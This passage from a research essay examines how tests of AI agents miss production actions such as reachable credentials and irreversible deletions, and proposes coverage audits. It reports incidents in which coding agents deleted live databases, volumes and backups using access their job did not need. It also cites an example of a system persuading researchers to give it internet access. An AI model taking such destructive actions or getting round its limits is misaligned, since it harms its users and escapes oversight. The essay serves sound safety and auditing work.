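| PocketOS, April 2026 | Likely | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Yes | Yes | Partly |

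The entries for missing actions, altered actions and input shift are less certain than the others because they compare production with a test, and the accounts of PocketOS and the Supabase database don't describe how anyone had tested the agents. These entries are therefore based on an assumed typical sandbox test, with the tools the developer meant to provide and a disposable copy of the data.

Some entries could reasonably be classified differently. Knight's reused setting is an altered action because it had a different effect on the eighth server, but it also started a function that the planned release no longer contained. The September deletion depended on junctions, which are part of the state the agent encountered. If the agent had never encountered a junction in testing, that is an input shift under the earlier definitions. If the test had included junctions but none that led to live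 files, the same script would have had a different effect in production, which is closer to an altered action.

All six incidents fit more than one column. This makes a count of causes depend almost entirely on the rule for counting:

- If a missing action counts whenever it probably contributed, it accounts for two of the six, Knight Capital and PocketOS.
- If it counts only when nothing else would have prevented the failure, it accounts for none. A second technician would have saved Knight, and a narrower token would have saved PocketOS.
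- If actions are identified by their effects, all six could count, since a test that its owners can reset never includes the permanent loss of live data or of real money.

These cases couldn't confirm the strong form of the claim even if there were more of them. They do weaken a simple version, that an agent fails because it acquires an unfamiliar tool. In four of the six, someone used a familiar kind of deletion and was wrong about what it would remove. Ordinary error appears in every row partly because the category is so broad. Almost any accident involves a decision that a more careful agent or person would not have made.

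The cases support the permissions explanation somewhat more. At least four involved access that the job didn't need, and removing that access would have prevented the damage in most of them. The GitLab incident is the clearest exception, because an engineer who rebuilds databases has to be able to delete them. GitLab decided to focus on faster recovery and clearer machine labels instead of blocking particular commands.

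### Larger collections of incidents

The largest relevant count comes from a vendor, the data-security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed them by hand. They verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses and found that in 188 of these, an AI system had damaged a company's production systems without any attacker.

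The incident counts are slightly inconsistent. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a sum of 218, so some incidents probably appear twice. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. Some examples also fit the definition only loosely. One concerns publicly accessible Sears customer records, which could have been exposed without any action by an agent.

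A more important problem is that Halamish and Tokarev classified the incidents by type of damage. They found that deletion was the largest group, and that almost all the deletions involved a coding agent with access to a command line or code repository and no confirmation step for destructive commands. This suggests that a confirmation step would have prevented many of them. But they didn't record whether the agents had the same commands in testing, so the 188 cases can't show how often an action was missing from a test.

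The lack of a confirmation step is also hard to interpret without knowing how common it is among agents that do no harm. Anthropic's study found that experienced users of Claude Code often let it proceed without asking for approval, so many incident reports would describe an agent without a confirmation step even if the step made no difference.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to agents' greater permissions, because it coincided with the spread of autonomous coding tools in companies. The timing is consistent with that, but use of the tools also grew quickly, so the number of accidents could have risen even if each session was no riskier than before. Journalists and users may also have become more interested in reporting accidents.

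The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue not run by a security vendor. Its editors group reports of the same event and list the systems involved, the alleged developers and the people harmed. The database lists the Supabase case as *Incident 1676* (2026) and attaches three reports, which are the developer's Reddit post and two articles about the same event. The entry dates the incident to 28 July, but one article puts it in early August, after Antipov had published his account on 30 July. Three reports of one event can therefore provide little evidence beyond one person's account, and can introduce new errors.

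Cyera drew some of its reports from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, so agreement among the three collections isn't independent confirmation. Keyword searches of such collections can also mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a "production server" and wiped a finished season. "Production" there may refer to making the programme, in which case the word doesn't distinguish a live system from a test.

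A dataset that could test the strong claim would need to record what the agent could do in its last test before each incident. It would also need the model version, requests and credentials from both testing and production. Developers have most of this information, but public reports seldom include it.

### Why incidents can't settle how often actions are missing

Even a dataset with all those details would contain only reported failures. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic public incidents and probably undercounts those that leave no trace. For example, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months, unlike a deleted database.

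Reporting bias can easily reverse a comparison. If missing actions were involved in 5% of failures, and people were 20 times as likely to report those failures as others because they do more damage, missing actions would appear in about 51% of reports. The bias could also run the other way, since a company that mistakenly gave an agent a dangerous credential has good reasons not to report it.

Incident reports also don't reveal how often failures happen, because they leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong. Nobody knows how many agents held a token like PocketOS's and never used it, or found one and asked the user what to do. Such an agent might delete a volume in one session out of a hundred or one out of ten million. The reports do show that the risk isn't zero, which is enough to justify including the situation in a test.

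A fuller test might also have missed any particular failure. To reproduce the PocketOS incident, evaluators would have needed a mismatched credential, a token in an unrelated file, and an API that deleted disposable volumes immediately. If the agent deleted the wrong volume in 1% of sessions under those conditions, a test with 20 sessions would miss the failure about 82% of the time.

Someone would also have to act on the result. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's losses, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

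Researchers could learn more from an incident by repeating it on disposable copies of the systems involved. They could give the same model the PocketOS task many times, with and without the token, and clearly label the production volume in half of each set. If removing the token led the agent to stop and ask, the extra power it gave the agent was probably decisive. If the label prevented the deletions, the agent's limited knowledge of its surroundings would be at least part of the cause.

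## How to audit which actions a test covers

PocketOS could have found the dangerous token before its agent did by searching the files the agent could read and checking what each credential in them allowed. An evaluator could then have compared those permissions with the ones the agent had in testing. No published standard covers this whole comparison, but researchers and public bodies have described many parts of it.

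The table combines them into one procedure. "Published" means researchers or evaluators already carry out or recommend the step. "Synthesis" means the step follows from the definitions and evidence in the earlier sections, but nobody seems to have tried it in this form.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| List what the production agent can do with its tools, permissions and reachable credentials | Published for declared tools, synthesis for credentials |
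| Group the actions into effect classes | Synthesis |
| Make the same list for the test | Published in outline |
| Compare the lists in both directions | Synthesis |
| Separate the actions the test offered from those the agent exercised | Published |
| Weight the results by frequency and severity | Synthesis |
| Repeat when tools or permissions change | Published |

### What coverage means in software testing

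Programmers measure how much of a program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes that the tests have produced at the points where the program chooses between paths. Low coverage shows that parts of the program have never run in a test, but a program with high coverage can still be incorrect.

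Agents have no widely accepted measure of test coverage, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). Developers rely on rules of thumb that differ between projects, such as trying known edge cases or accepting a certain failure rate. The paper calls for new measures, including coverage of tool-use patterns and of side effects on the environment. It adds that a single run may reveal little about an agent that behaves differently each time.

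The simplest measure, from *AgentAssay* (2026), divides the number of tools the agent used across all its tests by the number available to it. An agent that used 3 of its 10 tools has a tool coverage of 0.30. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. A command line is a single tool, so an agent that only listed the files in a folder would cover it completely. The measure also counts only the tools available during testing, so an agent that used all three tools in a sandbox would score 1.00 even if it had ten in production.

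Tests often miss much of the ordinary code around the model too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points in real agent projects where the software's next step depends on the model's output. Of the 165 points that handle tool actions, tests had produced every outcome at 63 (38%) and no outcome at 64. No other part of the software had better coverage. The paper suggests that tool actions are relatively easy to test because a tool's definition lists the values it accepts. Coverage was worse where a test has to recreate a changing situation, as it would for an agent that finds a credential halfway through a job.

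### Listing what the agent can do

A program can extract the tools that a developer has declared. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) did this for ten systems of cooperating agents by inspecting their source code. For each system, they graphed which tools each agent may and must not use, and which agents can hand work to each other. In an airline example, the seat-booking agent may change a passenger's seat, but the agent that answers general questions must not.

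If the developer has declared nothing about an agent and a tool, Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat the pair as unspecified and don't require a test of it. This makes sense for checking a specification, but the PocketOS token gave the agent a power its owner didn't know about. An audit therefore has to start from the running system. Auditors can log in with the agent's own account and search the files, settings and password stores it can read. They then look up what each credential allows, and try it on a disposable resource if the documentation is unclear. Some credentials open systems that contain more credentials, so the auditors repeat the search until they find nothing new.

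Auditors also need to check each route to an action, because a deletion may be recoverable when made through a service's dashboard but permanent when made through its API, as it was at Railway. The finished list would be valuable to an attacker, so it should record what each credential allows but not the credential itself.

The auditors then group the actions by effect. Two actions belong in the same class if seeing the agent handle one safely would make an evaluator confident that it would handle the other safely. Deleting one disposable table and deleting another would go together, but deleting a table and deleting its only backup would not. People will draw these lines differently. Human experts disagreed with about a fifth of the labels in Stein's census, even though it used only three broad classes. Two auditors should therefore group the actions separately and settle their differences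 before calculating coverage.

The same search in the sandbox produces a second list. Here are four entries from a comparison for the shop's coding agent:

| Effect | Production | Sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the layout of a table | Yes | Yes | Matched |
| Delete the backups | Yes, with the hosting credential | No | Missing |
| Restore the database in one second | No | Yes, with the reset command | Extra |
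| Delete customer records | Yes, until someone restores a backup | Yes, until the next rebuild | Altered |

An auditor who checks only whether every production action exists in the sandbox will find missing actions but overlook those that exist only in the sandbox, such as the reset command. Comparing lists of actions also won't reveal those that exist in both environments but behave differently, so the auditor also has to replay the same commands in the sandbox and in an isolated copy of production and compare the results.

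### Actions offered, exercised and declined

A test offers an action if the agent could have taken it, and the agent exercises the action by taking it in at least one run. Agents can leave many offered actions unexercised even when evaluators try to elicit all of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write scenarios designed to make each agent use each of its permitted tools, and let the model revise the scenarios a limited number of times. The agents still exercised only 54 of the 75 permitted agent-tool pairs (72%).

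An unused action is hard to interpret. An agent that never deleted a table may have considered it and decided against it, or may never have had a reason to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a tool restriction as tested only if the record contains direct evidence, such as a refusal, an attempted call or a blocked one. When their scenarios tempted agents to use forbidden tools, they found violations for 23 of 248 combinations.

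The same approach would work for dangerous actions the agent has permission to take. A test covers deleting the backups even if the agent doesn't delete them, as long as the agent could have, had some reason to, and left a record of what it did instead.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in June 2026. Three agents carried out 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as answering a customer or booking a flight. Each task had a list of safety criteria, for example that no email contained an access token. If the agent never sent an email, the evaluators marked that criterion as not applicable instead of counting it as a success.

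One agent passed 80.2% of the applicable criteria on the Korean tasks, but 67 of the 350 criteria (19.1%) didn't apply because it never reached the risky step. Its score across all 350 would be 84% if it had passed those 67 and 65% if it had failed them. Another agent scored 80.0% on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's test environment and 87.7% on the same tasks in Korea's. The share of criteria that didn't apply was 2.1% in Singapore's environment and 12.8% in Korea's, so the agent may have looked safer in Korea's partly because it reached fewer risky steps. The two environments also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

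### Several coverage figures for one test

Suppose the audit of the shop's coding agent finds 40 effect classes in production. The sandbox offers 34 of them, and the agent used 25 of those in the test. In a log of 5,000 actions from a limited release, 25 actions (0.5%) belong to the six classes missing from the sandbox. Four of those six are the agent's only irreversible classes: deleting the backups, deleting the disks that hold them, emailing customers and buying non-refundable server capacity.

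Affordance coverage can be written as

C = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ,

where cₖ is 1 if the test covers class k and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the weight that the auditor gives the class. The result depends on the weights and on what "covers" means.

| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Classes offered, equal weights | 34 / 40 | 85% |
| Classes exercised, equal weights | 25 / 40 | 62.5% |
| Classes offered, weighted by number of calls | 4,975 / 5,000 | 99.5% |
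| Classes offered, irreversible ones only | 0 / 4 | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The 99.5% is relevant to the agent's ordinary error rate, since nearly all the actions it takes in production are also possible in the test. The 0% is relevant to whether the shop should give the agent the hosting credential. A company that could publish just one figure would be tempted to choose the 99.5%, so an auditor should ask for all four and the names of the missing classes.

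Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the sample Anthropic studied appeared to be irreversible, so a test that left out every irreversible action could still cover 99.2% of the calls.

The auditor can also weight each class by its number of calls multiplied by the worst plausible cost of one mistake. If 20 of the 25 missing calls are irreversible and a mistake in each could cost $1 million, while a mistake in any other call costs $100, coverage is about 2.4%. That figure depends almost entirely on the $1 million, which is a guess, so an auditor who reports it should also report the assumed costs.

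Comparing the first two rows of the table helps with planning. The agent never used nine of the classes the sandbox offered, and the evaluators may only need to write better tasks to cover them. They have to change the sandbox to cover the six classes it lacks.

The frequencies are the hardest part of this calculation to get before a first release. The shop could estimate them from how often an earlier agent, or the staff who did the job before, used each power, though a new agent may use its powers at different rates.

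### Estimating the actions that nobody has seen

The auditors may have overlooked some effect classes, and the log can help them estimate how much they are missing. In the shop's log of 5,000 actions, 12 classes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next action will be of a kind not yet in the log is

U = f₁ / n = 12 / 5,000 = 0.24%,

where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of actions.

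If you remove one action from the log, the other 4,999 will include another of the same kind unless the removed action is one of the 12 whose kind appears only once. The removed action is therefore of a kind not found in the rest of the log in 12 cases out of 5,000, and the next action should be new about as often.

*STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software, recounts that Alan Turing developed such estimators while working on the Enigma codes. Ecologists use them to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to an undiscovered species. Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that generate many inputs to try to make other software fail. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Marcel Böhme's key observation was that testing is also a process of discovery, in which each new kind of program behaviour is a species. If a fuzzer hasn't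 exposed any errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that its next input will expose one, since a first error would be a new species.

The estimate requires the next action to come from the same source as the log. That means the same fuzzer testing the same program or, for the shop, the same agent with the same requests, tools and permissions. A sandbox log can only be used to estimate what happens in more sandbox runs. If the shop gives the agent a new credential, the old production log no longer supports the estimate.

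The simple formula also treats actions as independent, but agents take actions in bursts. If an agent sends customers five emails in one session and none in the next 499, email counts as a class seen five times, although only one session used it. Counting by session is more cautious. If the 5,000 actions came from 500 sessions and 18 classes appeared in only one session each, the next session should contain about 18/500, or 0.036, new classes on average. The estimate by action implies only 0.024 for an average session of ten actions.

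Defining classes more narrowly generally raises the estimate, because more of them will appear only once. With only 12 classes that appear once, the uncertainty from chance alone spans very roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. Even a precise estimate wouldn't measure severity, since the next new action could be as minor as renaming a file or as serious as closing the company's hosting account.

The earlier formula for missing a rare situation, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the probability that an agent with failure rate p never fails on n independent occasions. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 occasions without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

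The upper limit a test can set on a failure's rate depends on how many occasions the agent had to commit that failure. If the evaluators run 600 tests but the agent could have deleted the wrong database in only 60, the upper limit for that failure is 5%, not 0.5%. For the backups, there were no occasions, so the test sets no limit. Repeating one task 300 times limits the failure rate only for that task.

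Evaluators can use the rule to decide how many runs each class needs. To get the upper limit down to 0.1% for each of the four irreversible classes, they would need about 3,000 occasions per class, or 12,000 in total. In the shop's log, 20 of the agent's 5,000 actions are irreversible. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an irreversible action would go wrong about once in every 250,000 actions of any kind. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm losing the backups would do and how many actions the agent takes in a year.

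### Command lines, combinations and dangerous tests

A command line can run any program, including one that the agent has just written, so nobody can list every action it allows. A browser with a user's login is similar, since it allows whatever the user could do on every site. Auditors can instead list the systems that the agent can reach and what its account can do to each. For example, eight systems and five operations (read, create, change, delete and send) give at most 40 classes of action, no matter how many commands exist.

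A list of actions built from permissions is complete only if the agent cannot get around those permissions. An agent that finds a security flaw can do things that no permission allows, and an agent can also ask a colleague to run a command for it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a very capable system that can reach the outside world only through a terminal for talking to researchers, and persuades them to give it internet access. For agents with strong security skills, auditors would also need people to attack the sandbox and the production account from the agent's position.

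Combinations of actions are harder to audit. Reading a private file and publishing a page can each be harmless, but copying one into the other may leak a secret. One of the Korean tasks tested this by asking agents to move a private project's configuration, which contained passwords and access tokens, into a public template. Two of the three agents met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but none of the three met every safety criterion in more than 10% of its runs. An audit that checked the file-reading and publishing tools separately would have marked both as covered.

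Forty effect classes give 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 sequences of three. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to search such sequences with a language model. The model first proposed realistic chains of tool calls that could go wrong, for example because the agent silently chose between two matching bank accounts. It then wrote user requests that would lead to these chains.

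To measure what existing safety benchmarks had missed, Chen and colleagues turned each benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules and added the rules to the agent's instructions. If the agent still behaved unsafely in a newly generated case, they counted that case as uncovered. This happened in more than 20% of the generated cases across three benchmarks and 12 environments. The generated cases used the same tools as the benchmarks, so a test can cover every tool and still miss unsafe behavior.

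The 20% is a share of cases that a model wrote to cause trouble, so it isn't an estimate of how often real agents misbehave. The main experiments used small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Some cases may have stayed unsafe because the model ignored a relevant rule, which would be a weakness of the model rather than a gap in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found every unsafe sequence, since the possibilities are unbounded.

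An auditor with limited time could start with pairs of actions in which one reads sensitive information and the other sends information out or does something destructive. If the shop's agent can read three sensitive sources and send information through four channels, that makes only 12 pairs to check. This would miss longer chains, but it would include the kind of leak in the Korean task.

Some actions are too dangerous to test on live systems. A disposable copy is enough for testing actions on the backups. Where no copy is possible, evaluators can block the call and count attempts, or use a tool simulator. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar choice for severe misuse, where testing the harmful capability directly would be dangerous. The institute may test a related, safer capability instead, and says evaluators then need evidence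 from domain experts that the substitute is appropriate.

An audit should record which method the evaluators used, such as a working copy or a blocked call. Evaluators can see what the agent does after a deletion succeeds if they use a working copy, but if they block the call, they learn only that the agent tried. Combining both in one coverage figure would hide this difference.

Testing in a copy can also be impractical for a service that involves other people. Baek and colleagues ran most of their tools on local or imitation servers, partly to prevent irreversible actions in the real world. But they found Slack, a workplace messaging service, hard to reproduce, so they connected the agents to a real workspace. This made messaging more realistic, but other people in the workspace could have seen a mistaken message.

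### Adding the action or removing it

When an audit finds an action that the production agent has but the test lacks, the team can add it to the test or remove it from the production agent. The security principle of least privilege favours removing any action the job doesn't require, since it adds risk without benefit. Removal works no matter how the model behaves, and it makes the existing test more relevant because fewer production actions are missing from it.

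Suppose the shop removes the four irreversible classes. The sandbox then offers 34 of production's remaining 36 classes, so coverage rises from 85% to 94.4% with no new test runs. Under Kahani and Bagherzadeh's formula, the irreversible category would count as fully covered because it is empty.

But the agent used those classes 20 times in the 5,000 logged actions, presumably for real work. If an employee takes over and each case needs five minutes, that is 100 minutes of work, which seems worthwhile to protect the backups. Blocking email for an agent whose main job is to email customers would leave staff with much more work. People can also make the same mistakes, as the engineer at GitLab did. And staff who find the restrictions inconvenient may lend the agent their own credentials, which would give it powers not recorded in the audit.

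Adding the action to the test is better when the agent needs it. Evaluators can then learn how the agent uses it and whether clearer instructions or labels would prevent mistakes. They also gain some evidence about what the agent might do with similar powers later. However, they must build a realistic copy and make sure that nothing in it leads to the live system. Adding six disposable resources would immediately raise the share of classes offered to 100%, but the share exercised would stay at 62.5% until the agent used them.

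Neither method is complete. A removed capability may still be reachable through a forgotten access token, and a test with no failures in n trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The shop can also make the action less dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues suggest guardrails that require an agent to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or creates new copies of itself. A spending limit, or a delay before deletion like the one Railway introduced, would reduce the damage from a mistake. Evaluators should then repeat the test, because an agent with information about the delay may delete things more readily.

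It makes sense for most companies to first remove the powers an agent doesn't need, then limit the damage the remaining ones can do, and then build tests for those that are still dangerous. Building tests is the expensive part, and this order leaves fewer to build. The approach suits developers of general-purpose agents less well, because they have to test a wider set of powers than any one customer uses.

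### Who asks for audits of affordances

Sharkey and colleagues made the broadest proposal in 2023, calling for audits of changes in affordances, including guardrails and scaffolding as well as tools. Each audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. Auditing changes this way would probably be unworkable for a company that updates its agent's tools each week.

The AI Security Institute proposes a narrower trigger, which is to retest after significant changes to a released system, such as connecting the model to web search or other software. It presented this as a more sophisticated approach for the future and said it wasn't making firm recommendations. It also divides its tests into levels, from automated checks that take a few days to expert studies that take several weeks, and moves up a level if the results are worrying.

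A company could adapt those levels to its tools. A program would repeat the search for permissions and credentials whenever the configuration changes. If the change adds no new class of effects and makes no existing class harder to undo, the company could run only the automated tests. A new class of irreversible effects would require new tasks and a decision by a person.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes a standard summary of who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, how it worked, what access the auditors had, how the integrity of the process was protected and who reviewed it. The summary would also state what would make the results obsolete, such as a change in the system's components or in the setting where people use it. A list of missing effect classes would fit into the part on what the evaluation covered.

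Existing reports seldom contain this much context. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, based only on what the reports disclosed. Each item received 0 if it was absent, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for the auditors' access and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only some reports described the scaffolding in detail.

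Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and want a finding to expire automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. They recommend occasional deep reviews, reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring for configuration changes. In the shop's case, one assumption might be that the agent can reach only three named credentials. A program could check this every night and mark the audit as out of date if a fourth appears.

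The European Commission's code of practice contains the most detailed official wording. It lets providers use changes in affordances to help decide when to run lighter evaluations. Providers must also update the safety report they give the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. One such reason the code gives is a material change in affordances, such as access to additional tools. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

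For their most capable models, providers also update the report at least every six months, but they are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. To claim the exemption honestly, a provider needs a record of the earlier affordances. The code also suggests that providers can support an evaluation's validity by documenting how its environment differs from the real world. Comparing effect classes would be one way to do this.

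The code doesn't require a coverage figure, and providers judge which changes are material. Its requirement to match tool access also covers planned products and known products that use similar models. Following the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission would enforce those duties.

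The Singapore–Korea evaluation documents some such differences. Baek and colleagues state that Singapore's imitation servers offered only some of the real servers' tools, though their main comparison of the two setups doesn't list the missing ones. Both institutes used the same tasks, models and scoring criteria but built their environments independently. The best agent completed Singapore's tasks correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's. The environments differed in their tools, simulated users and limits on run length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of affordances alone. It does suggest that a list of tasks and a model's name aren't enough to reproduce a result.

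The European code was written with the expectation that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. It places no obligations on the online shop, which chose to give its agent the hosting credential and is the only party that knows what the credential gives access to.
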